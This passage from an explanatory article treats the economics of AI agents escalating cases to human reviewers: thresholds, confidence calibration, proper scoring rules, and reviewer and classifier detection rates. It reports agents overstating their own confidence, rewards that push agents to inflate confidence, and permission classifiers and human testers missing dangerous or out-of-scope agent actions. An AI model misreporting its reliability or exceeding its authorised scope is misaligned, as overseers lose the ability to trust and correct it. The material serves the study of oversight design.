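Doubling the bias quadruples the waste, so a small bias does little harm on refunds. In the earlier example, a two-point bias in either direction changes nothing for the 1,000 refunds, but it does much more harm on the 1,000 account changes. Of those account changes, 300 had a p of 0.98. Two points of overconfidence lift these 300 cases above the threshold of 0.9975, which raises the total cost from $3,200 to $13,700. Two points of underconfidence would make the agent escalate all 1,000 account changes, for a total of $5,000.

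### The thresholds that language models apply

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models from four families choose between acting and escalating, using five datasets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. As a robustness check, six of the models also predicted whom people would want a driverless car to save in an accident. Those six models escalated at least 68% of the driverless-car dilemmas, whether or not they were given information about their accuracy.

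Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a signal, a sentence about how well a simple statistical rule predicts cases of that kind. For example, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made its prediction. In the second turn, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

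The signal supplied an accuracy, so the researchers could study a model's threshold separately from its estimate of its own ability. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%. The last column below uses the earlier audit formula, 1/(1 − t), to show how large the loss from an error would have to be to justify each threshold.

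| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost implied, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. The line is only a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The prompts gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get a much more cautious agent without changing any setting, and it could not have predicted this from either model's size or family. Newer models have overtaken all eight, so a company should test its own model rather than rely on these figures.

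The researchers then removed the signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the signal, for instance, they took its estimate to be the stated accuracy at which it had also escalated 30%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect because it assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, not its threshold.

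GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the errors were much larger in individual conditions. They ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. A company should therefore check an agent's calibration separately for refunds and account changes.

### Teaching a model the costs

In a further test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju scored two models against the best policy when an error costs four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 0.75. Some prompts stated this cost ratio, and some runs let the model reason longer before deciding. The signal was present in all of them. The table gives the share of correct escalation decisions.

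| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes to improve much. With more reasoning alone, its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less and acted on too many doubtful cases.

Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in almost every test at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film dataset, which the researchers had left out of the training.

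Without the signal, the model's score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it started from an accuracy it had made up, typically between 75% and 85%. The scores overstate how well this worked, because any accuracy in that range leads to acting when the cost ratio is 2 and to escalating when it is 8 or more. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure affects the decision, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

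So the model had learned the arithmetic of escalation but not how reliable it was. The arithmetic is the easy part, because a line of ordinary code can compare p with 0.90 without error. The company still needs a way to estimate p, the probability that the agent will handle a given refund request correctly.

### Asking the agent for a number

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is the agent itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

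| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The estimates were far too high and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These were hard tasks, and a refund agent may well judge its own work more accurately. But a company that used such estimates unchecked would let through work that fails most of the time.

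### Guard bands

Factories also make decisions from imperfect readings. If a part measures just inside its limit, there can be nearly a 50% chance that its true size is outside. Metrologists, who study measurement, therefore accept only parts whose readings are inside the limit by some margin, called a guard band. Mimbs (2010), in *Conformance Testing*, credits Alan Eagle, Frank Grubbs and Helen Coon with pioneering the analysis of these risks in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Grubbs and Coon published their paper on setting test limits relative to specification limits in 1954.

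*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes a common margin of 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement, roughly the standard deviation of the gauge's error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a part that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit.

A guard band makes the factory reject more good parts. In one of OIML's examples, a machine makes 1,500-ohm resistors, and 10 in every 100 are more than 0.2 ohms off. With a guard band of 0.02 ohms, the factory catches nine of the ten bad resistors but also rejects seven of the 90 good ones. For a support agent, the equivalent of a rejected good part is a needless review.

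A company could add a guard band to its escalation threshold. If the agent is overconfident by 5 points, raising the refund threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 cancels the bias. If the agent is unbiased, the same change sends refunds with a p between 0.90 and 0.95 to a reviewer for no benefit. OIML's guide assumes that users have already corrected any significant systematic error they know of, and uses guard bands for the remaining uncertainty.

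Random errors in a confidence score need correcting even if they average to zero. Suppose that 800 refund requests have a p of 0.85 and 200 have a p of 0.95, and that the agent's score is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. About 500 requests then score 0.90, roughly 400 with a p of 0.85 and 100 with a p of 0.95. The agent is right on only 87% of these, so acting costs an average of $6.50 per request, and it should escalate them.

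If the group sizes were reversed, the agent would be right on 93% of the requests with a score of 0.90. Acting would cost $3.50, and a guard band would only cause needless reviews. The right correction to a raw score depends on the mix of cases that receive that score, and it can raise or lower the score.

Calibration makes this correction by replacing the score of 0.90 with 0.87 or 0.93. A calibrated probability needs no further margin because the expected loss from acting, (1 − p)c_e, is linear in p. When p varies among cases with the same score, their average loss therefore equals the loss at their average p. In the 93% example, a fifth of the requests have an expected loss of $7.50 and the rest have one of $2.50, so the average is $3.50, or 0.07 × $50. Telling the two groups apart would save money, but that requires a better estimate of p, which a stricter threshold does not provide.

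Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same equivalence for factories. Engineers often approve a production process if a small sample suggests its output stays comfortably within the limits. Jiang and Yang calculate how far the estimated capability should exceed the requirement, given the costs of approving a bad process and rejecting a good one. If wrongly approving a process costs nine times as much as wrongly rejecting one, the margin is 1.28 standard errors. Under their assumptions, this gives the same decisions as approving a process whenever the probability that it is bad is 10% or less. An engineer who used that 10% cutoff and also added a margin would count the uncertainty twice. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly describes guard bands as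 implicit approximations to cost-based cutoffs.

The right margin for measurement error also depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the television factory's voltmeter has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 volts. A guard band of twice that uncertainty would narrow the tolerance from 4 volts to 3. But Taguchi's loss rises smoothly through 4 volts. If the reading is an unbiased estimate, the expected loss for a set that reads r volts off target is 0.375 × (r² + 0.5²), which reaches the $6 cost of adjustment at r = 3.97. The correct margin is therefore 0.03 volts rather than 1 volt.

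A margin on a calibrated probability can make sense if the total loss is not linear. For example, a contract might impose a large penalty once more than 5% of refunds are wrong. The company then has to consider how uncertain its error rate is, as well as the average error rate.

### Recalibrating on logged outcomes

To recalibrate an agent, a company collects past cases with the agent's stated confidence and the correct outcome. It can group the cases by confidence and replace each stated value with the share the agent got right in that group. If the agent was right on 85% of refunds where it stated about 0.90, the company treats 0.90 as 0.85 from then on. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the cases, which needs less data than separate groups.

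Platt scaling can remove nearly all of the bias in an agent's stated confidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success across groups of cases, from 0.42 to 0.01. That result comes from only 100 tasks, so the gap will probably be larger on new cases.

Recalibration did not make the estimates more informative, because a curve that always rises keeps cases in the same order and leaves the AUROC at 0.58. Since the agent succeeded on 35% of tasks and could hardly tell which ones, most of its recalibrated estimates would probably be well below the refund threshold of 0.90, and it would escalate almost everything. Escalating is the right decision given those estimates, but it saves almost no reviews.

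The amount of data needed depends on the threshold. With 200 logged refunds near a confidence of 0.90, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point bias in most cases. For account changes, the company has to establish that fewer than one in 400 actions is wrong. Even if it checks 400 and finds no errors, the true rate could easily be higher. It would need about 1,200 checked cases with no errors to be 95% confident.

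The log also has to include errors that nobody complains about. A customer who wrongly receives a $50 refund usually has no reason to object, so a company that counts only complaints will overestimate the agent's accuracy. Staff should therefore check a random sample of the refunds that the agent issued on its own. They should also repeat the check regularly, since an agent's reliability can drift within weeks, as it did for the interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied.

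### Finding a more informative signal

Recalibration doesn't change how cases are ranked, so a company whose agent can't tell good decisions from bad ones needs a different signal. Kaddour and colleagues tried telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the code was correct. In one task, the agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of success. The agent told to look for bugs gave the fix a 25% chance, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out a required field.

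Across all tasks, this prompt reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so recalibration would have achieved more at lower cost. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. With only 100 tasks, these improvements in ranking successes above failures could still be due to chance.

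The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 a task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one. On refunds, the extra $0.29 would pay for itself if the bug-hunting review avoided one needless $5 review in every 17 cases.

For all three models, estimates made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, though the differences were again too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution anchors the reviewing agent, which then gives less weight to how hard the task was. Taking the lower of the two estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5.

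Another option is repeated sampling, where the company runs the agent several times on the same request and counts how often it reaches the same decision. A refund the agent approves in six of ten runs is presumably more doubtful than one it approves in all ten. The count is still a raw score and needs recalibration. It also misses mistakes that the agent repeats across runs, such as misreading the refund policy.

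A company with enough records can train a separate model to predict whether the agent's proposal is correct, an approach researchers have tried in content moderation. This predictor can use the request, the proposal and any of the signals above. It is limited by the number of errors available for training, as was the river-temperature model of Yu and colleagues. Refund errors are common enough to make this method realistic, but errors in account changes may be too rare.

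### Rewarding honest confidence

A company that trains its own agent can include confidence in the training reward. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated confidence once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to minimise the expected penalty. The best-known example is the Brier score, (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. The proof that it is proper is short:

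- The agent is right with probability p, so the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c².
- This equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p).
- The second term does not depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c = p.

With p = 0.85 and a penalty equal to the squared difference between c and Y, reporting 0.85 has an expected penalty of 0.1275, and reporting 1 has one of 0.15. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, reporting 0.85 has the higher expected penalty, at 0.255, while reporting 1 still has one of 0.15. Training on the absolute difference would push the agent towards claiming certainty whenever p is above one half.

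The Brier score is also directly connected to the break-even rule. Suppose the ratio of review cost to error cost varies from case to case and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the agent applies the break-even rule to its stated confidence, its expected loss, as a fraction of the error cost, is half the Brier penalty plus an amount that its confidence can't affect. The Brier score is therefore a sensible target for an agent whose costs vary widely, but an agent that always uses a threshold of 0.90 needs its confidence to be accurate mainly around 0.90.

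Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at each step of a task its probability of eventually succeeding. The training reward depended on how closely the estimate matched the outcome. In a simulated household, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

In a simulated online shop, Hathidara compared six rewards for training an agent's confidence. The confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 before training and between 0.82 and 0.88 afterwards. Some of this gain could reflect cues such as the number of steps taken and the length of the output, which together reached 0.80 without using the agent's confidence. After Hathidara removed the influence of those cues, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.81.

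One of the six rewards used the plain distance, which encourages claims of certainty, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84, about as high as the rest. That score doesn't make it safe for setting thresholds, because AUROC depends only on the order of the cases and can't show whether confidence is too high overall.

A reward for finishing tasks can also inflate confidence. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each refund it decides correctly on its own, and 0 for errors or escalations. The average reward is then p for acting and 0 for escalating, so training favours a stated confidence above the threshold, whatever the value of p.

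It is unclear how much this explains the overconfidence of existing agents. When Hathidara trained the model without any reward for confidence, the AUROC was only 0.56, which shows that its confidence was uninformative but not necessarily inflated. About a third of the combinations that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested showed no overconfidence. Agents also don't consistently favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave higher estimates to its own code than to other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro gave higher estimates to GPT's code than to its own, and both were overconfident whether or not the code was their own.

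Adding a Brier penalty to a reward for finishing may not remove the agent's incentive to overstate its confidence. If p is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.90, reporting 0.90 adds an expected penalty of just 0.05² = 0.0025 and lets the agent act for an expected reward of 0.85. The company should base the task reward on its real costs. If an error costs 1, escalating a refund should cost 0.10. At p = 0.85, acting then loses 0.15 on average and escalating loses 0.10, so the agent does better by reporting 0.85 and handing the case over.

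## What if reviewers miss errors or run out of time?

The threshold q − c_r/c_e applies when a reviewer decides the case independently and is right with probability q. Many reviewers instead see the agent's proposed refund and approve or reject it, so they help only when they notice a wrong proposal.

### Checking a proposal

The detection rate, d, is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer catches when checking its proposals. If the reviewer never overturns a right action, the rule follows from the same comparison as before:

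- Acting costs (1 − p)c_e on average.
- Escalating costs c_r, plus (1 − p)(1 − d)c_e for the errors that the reviewer misses.
- Escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × d × c_e > c_r.
- Rearranging gives p < 1 − c_r/(d × c_e).

With a reviewer who catches 89% of wrong refunds, the threshold is 1 − 5/44.50, or about 0.89. With one who catches 13.6%, it is 1 − 5/6.80, or about 0.26. An agent choosing between issuing and declining a refund is normally at least 50% sure of its choice, so it never escalates at a threshold of 0.26. If the catch rate d is below c_r/c_e, here 0.10, checking a refund costs more than it saves at any value of p.

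Worse reviewers should get fewer cases because a $5 check that misses most errors prevents little loss. The check can still be worth paying for when errors are expensive. On an account change with p = 0.98, the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.136 × $2,000 = $5.44, slightly more than the review costs.

A checker can also be useful where a reviewer who decides afresh would raise the expected cost. For the same account change, the expected loss is $40 if the agent acts alone. A reviewer who decides afresh and is right 95% of the time brings the expected cost to $105, because that reviewer is wrong more often than the agent. A checker who catches only half of the agent's errors brings it to $25.

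That advantage shrinks if checkers also reject correct actions. Let f be the share of correct actions that they overturn, and assume that a wrongful rejection costs as much as any other error. The agent should then escalate when d(1 − p) − f × p > c_r/c_e. With d = 0.89 and f = 0.02, the refund threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.87. If the reviewer ignores the proposal, then d = q and f = 1 − q, so the left side becomes q − p, as in the rule for a fresh decision.

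Some errors are hard to see in a finished piece of work. *VADE* (2026), a paper on producing training data for AI agents, tested inspection on 133 defects in financial and legal analyses, all previously found by redoing the analyses independently. Two inspectors read the faulty versions in turn, the second with the first one's report. They mostly found missing evidence and wrong numbers, but missed seven of the 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The test covered only defects that redoing the work had exposed, so it doesn't show what inspection might catch that a second analysis would miss.

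### Fallible inspectors in factories

Quality engineers have studied the same weakness in human inspectors. In *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, Ballou and Pazer (1982) modelled a production line with several stages to find where to put inspection stations for the lowest cost per good unit that the customer accepts. They distinguished predictable inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from erratic ones, whose error rates vary at random.

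Under certain conditions, the level of predictable error had a large effect on the best number of stations, their placement and the cost, while random variation around that level had little effect. One possible reason is that, under the checker's rule, the loss a review prevents, (1 − p) × d × c_e, is proportional to d. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors on half the days and 90% on the rest is therefore worth the same on average as one who always catches 70%, provided the bad days are unrelated to the cases. A reviewer who does worst when the most expensive cases arrive is worth less than their average catch rate suggests.

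A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. *The Two Inspector Problem*, a paper on human inspection, describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each successive reinspection. Suppose the first reviewer catches 60% of wrong account changes and the second catches 40% of what remains. At p = 0.98, the second review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $6.40, so it just justifies its $5 cost. On a refund with p = 0.80, it prevents an expected loss of only $1.60, so it isn't worth the cost.

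If people reviewing a support agent's work also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, d will fall as the agent improves, and a company that measured d with an early version will later overestimate it.

### What people catch in a coding agent

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between human reviewers and the classifier that was replacing permission prompts in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

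| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier caught 937 (89%). Adding human review after the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed. At that rate of about 5%, a second check that costs $5 is worthwhile only if the expected loss from the remaining errors is above about $97.

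The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the drop may reflect which testers remained late in a session, since people who approve quickly see more prompts. The refund threshold would be 0.41 at a 17% catch rate, but no refund would be worth reviewing at 5%.

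These numbers probably understate what a careful reviewer can do. The testers were not risking their own codebases, and each saw only one dangerous command. But they knew they were in a study, which might have made them more alert than usual. The experiment measured missed dangerous commands, but not how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped a safe one. The company that ran it also sells the classifier. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

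How an agent asks for approval also seems to matter. Users approve nearly all individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though plans may simply contain more to object to. Still, a company could reasonably expect a reviewer to catch more errors when reading one summary of a difficult refund than when approving every database lookup behind it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences between users could explain part of the gap.

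### When the reviewer is a classifier

A classifier costs far less than $5 a check, so the main limits on its use are missed errors and false blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real agent actions and missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

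The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of bad actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage prevents 8.1 false blocks per 100 ordinary actions but misses about 10.4 more of every 100 bad ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the second stage reduces the expected loss only if the loss from a missed bad action is less than about 780 times the loss from a false block.

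An independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for operations work, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it evaluated, and 81.0% of all out-of-scope actions went ahead. The second figure is higher because the classifier doesn't evaluate edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions. An agent can often make the same change by editing a file as by running a command.

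Ji and colleagues think the result differs from Anthropic's 17% because the workload was different, and they don't consider the two contradictory. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The built-in checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

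| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not measured |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions and ordinary traffic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |

Yang and colleagues also found out why the checker missed out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without limiting it to the user's own, and the checker approved deleting someone else's. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a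 block. False blocks on another set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the rule worked far better. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, then had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. When each of the three agents redid the 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

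Suppose a refund checker had these error rates and cost nothing to run. If a wrongful rejection costs as much as a wrong refund, the agent should use the checker when p is below d/(d + f). Without the rule, this threshold is 0.33/0.75 = 0.44, so the checker does more harm than good for any agent that is right at least half the time. With the rule, the threshold rises to 0.92/0.94 = 0.98. A company may therefore gain more from writing down its refund policy than from buying a better checker.

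The detection rate depends on the combination of reviewer, case and instructions, so a company can't take it from somebody else's experiment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad outputs in with those awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. This should happen under a normal workload, since a reviewer with one case will catch a much larger share of errors than the same person with 80.

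### More cases than reviewers can handle

So far, the agent could escalate whenever a review was worth its cost. In practice, a review team has a fixed number of hours. The same framework advises companies to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. The agent then has to decide which cases should get the available time.

When reviewer time is short, the solution is to rank cases by the expected loss that a review avoids per minute, which is (1 − p) × d × c_e divided by the length of the review in minutes. Suppose reviewer time costs $1 a minute and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Reviewing a refund takes five minutes and still costs $5. Reviewing an account change now takes ten minutes and costs $10, because the reviewer phones the customer. The following cases arrive in one day.

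| Cases | p | Loss avoided per review | Loss avoided per minute | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 account changes | 0.97 | $48.00 | $4.80 | 100 |
| 10 refunds | 0.60 | $16.00 | $3.20 | 50 |
| 20 refunds | 0.80 | $8.00 | $1.60 | 100 |
| 10 account changes | 0.992 | $12.80 | $1.28 | 100 |

Every review avoids more than $1 of loss a minute, so with unlimited time the company would do them all. That would take 350 minutes and the team has only 200, so the order of review considerably affects how much loss it avoids. The team should review the first two groups and half of the third.

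| Order of review | Loss avoided in 200 minutes |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | about $530 |
| Lowest confidence first | $560 |
| Largest loss avoided per case | $704 |
| Largest loss avoided per minute | $720 |

Ranking by confidence does badly because reviewers spend 100 minutes on refunds at p = 0.80 before they finish the account changes at p = 0.97. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Its ranking uses predictions of how a human reader would respond to a case and how much that response would improve the decision, whereas a ranking by the model's uncertainty accounts for neither the losses nor the reader.

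An agent that handles customers one at a time can't wait until evening to rank the day's cases. It can get the same result with a shadow price, an extra charge for using up scarce time. The last minute of review in the example avoids $1.60 of loss and costs $1, so the shadow price is $0.60 a minute. A refund review then costs $5 + $3 = $8, and an account-change review costs $10 + $6 = $16. The thresholds are:

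- refunds: 1 − 8/(0.8 × 50) = 0.80, down from 0.875
- account changes: 1 − 16/(0.8 × 2,000) = 0.99, down from about 0.994

The company reviews only some of the refunds at p = 0.80 because they are exactly at the threshold. It can also use the shadow price to decide when to add staff. Another 50 minutes of review would cost $50 and avoid $80 of loss.

Factories have the same problem when they can't inspect everything. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* works out where on a production line to inspect, and how intensively, when the total effort is limited.

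### Queues and shorter reviews

The right shadow price changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a queue of cases waiting for reviewers who are always right. The threshold is 1 − M/c_e, where M is the cost of the review plus the expected future cost of making the queue longer. If a busy afternoon raises M from $5 to $12, the refund threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.76. When reviewers can clear each case before the next one arrives, M equals the review cost and the basic rule applies.

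Saketos and colleagues also have the system learn its own accuracy as it runs, but it gets feedback only on the cases it escalates. If lucky early results make its accuracy at some confidence level look too high, it stops escalating those cases and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, so it escalates more until it has enough evidence.

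Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a queueing model in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. That factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so the wait grows almost fivefold between those two levels if nothing else changes. Missed errors lengthen the queue further, because some come back to the same staff as complaints and corrections.

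In this model, busy reviewers are right to check less. Each extra minute on a case catches fewer errors than the minute before, and some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. The detection rate after r minutes is D(1 − e^(−κr)), where D is the largest share of errors any review can catch and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose D is 0.9 and κ is 0.3 per minute. For a refund with p = 0.60, the best review lasts 5.6 minutes and catches 73% of errors when time costs $1 a minute. When reviewers are busier and time costs $1.60 a minute, the best review lasts 4.1 minutes and catches 63%. The highest p at which a review is worth starting also falls, from about 0.93 to 0.88.

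If a company's detection rate drops in a busy week, its reviewers may be dividing their time sensibly rather than getting careless. The remedy is then more reviewers or fewer escalations.

### Assigning cases to a team

Most teams have several reviewers with different strengths and hours. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such teams called DeCCaF. One model estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second predicts how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's worth, to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

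The second model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. Most earlier methods for several experts need every expert's decision on every case, which few companies have. Analysts' capacities are used only when the solver runs, so the company doesn't have to retrain anything when an analyst is on holiday. Alves and colleagues also argue against training the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep, because if reviewers are suddenly unavailable, it has to decide the cases it is worst at.

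DeCCaF was tested on a million synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongful rejection. DeCCaF matched or beat the alternatives in every scenario and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

No real analyst took part, and the tests gave the classifier and each analyst roughly a tenth of the cases. That split is a fair way to test how the method matches cases to people, but it doesn't show how many cases the company should have sent to them. The objective contains no review cost, so a company would need to add one before using the method to set a threshold.

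### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst is as good on the last case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that drops this assumption. Its simulated experts improve slightly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve as they handle more cases. FALCON uses the current case and the number of cases the expert has already handled to learn when to stop deferring to the expert. A multiplier raises the penalty for deferring whenever the system exceeds its budget of human decisions, and so works like a shadow price learned during training.

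FALCON was more accurate than the best alternative when accuracy was averaged over all possible divisions of work between the AI and the expert. On a set of photographs, its advantage was 5.0 percentage points when experts tired rapidly and 0.8 points when they hardly tired. Across the four datasets in the main comparison, the advantage was between 0.9 and 3.0 points.

Reviewer fatigue adds to the cost of an escalation, because each review makes later ones less accurate. Suppose each refund review lowers d by 0.2 percentage points for the next 50 reviews, and each of those refunds has an expected loss of $20 before review. The added cost is 0.002 × 50 × $20 = $2, which raises the review cost from $5 to $7. With d = 0.8, the refund threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.825. The added cost is zero for the last review of the day.

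The curves in FALCON are assumptions, although Zhang and colleagues tested one based on real people. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still beat the other methods when experts declined in this way. A drop of that size would lower the refund agent's threshold only from 0.87 to 0.85. Tired but attentive reviewers are a much smaller problem than reviewers who approve by reflex. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session.

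*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden, deliberately including many difficult ones. Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, then labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less, but the result suggests that d depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

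Turan's loss function assigns a loss of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing a forbidden one. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, the policy with the lowest loss on this set is to escalate almost everything. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first C reviews and whose reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

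| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | If the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

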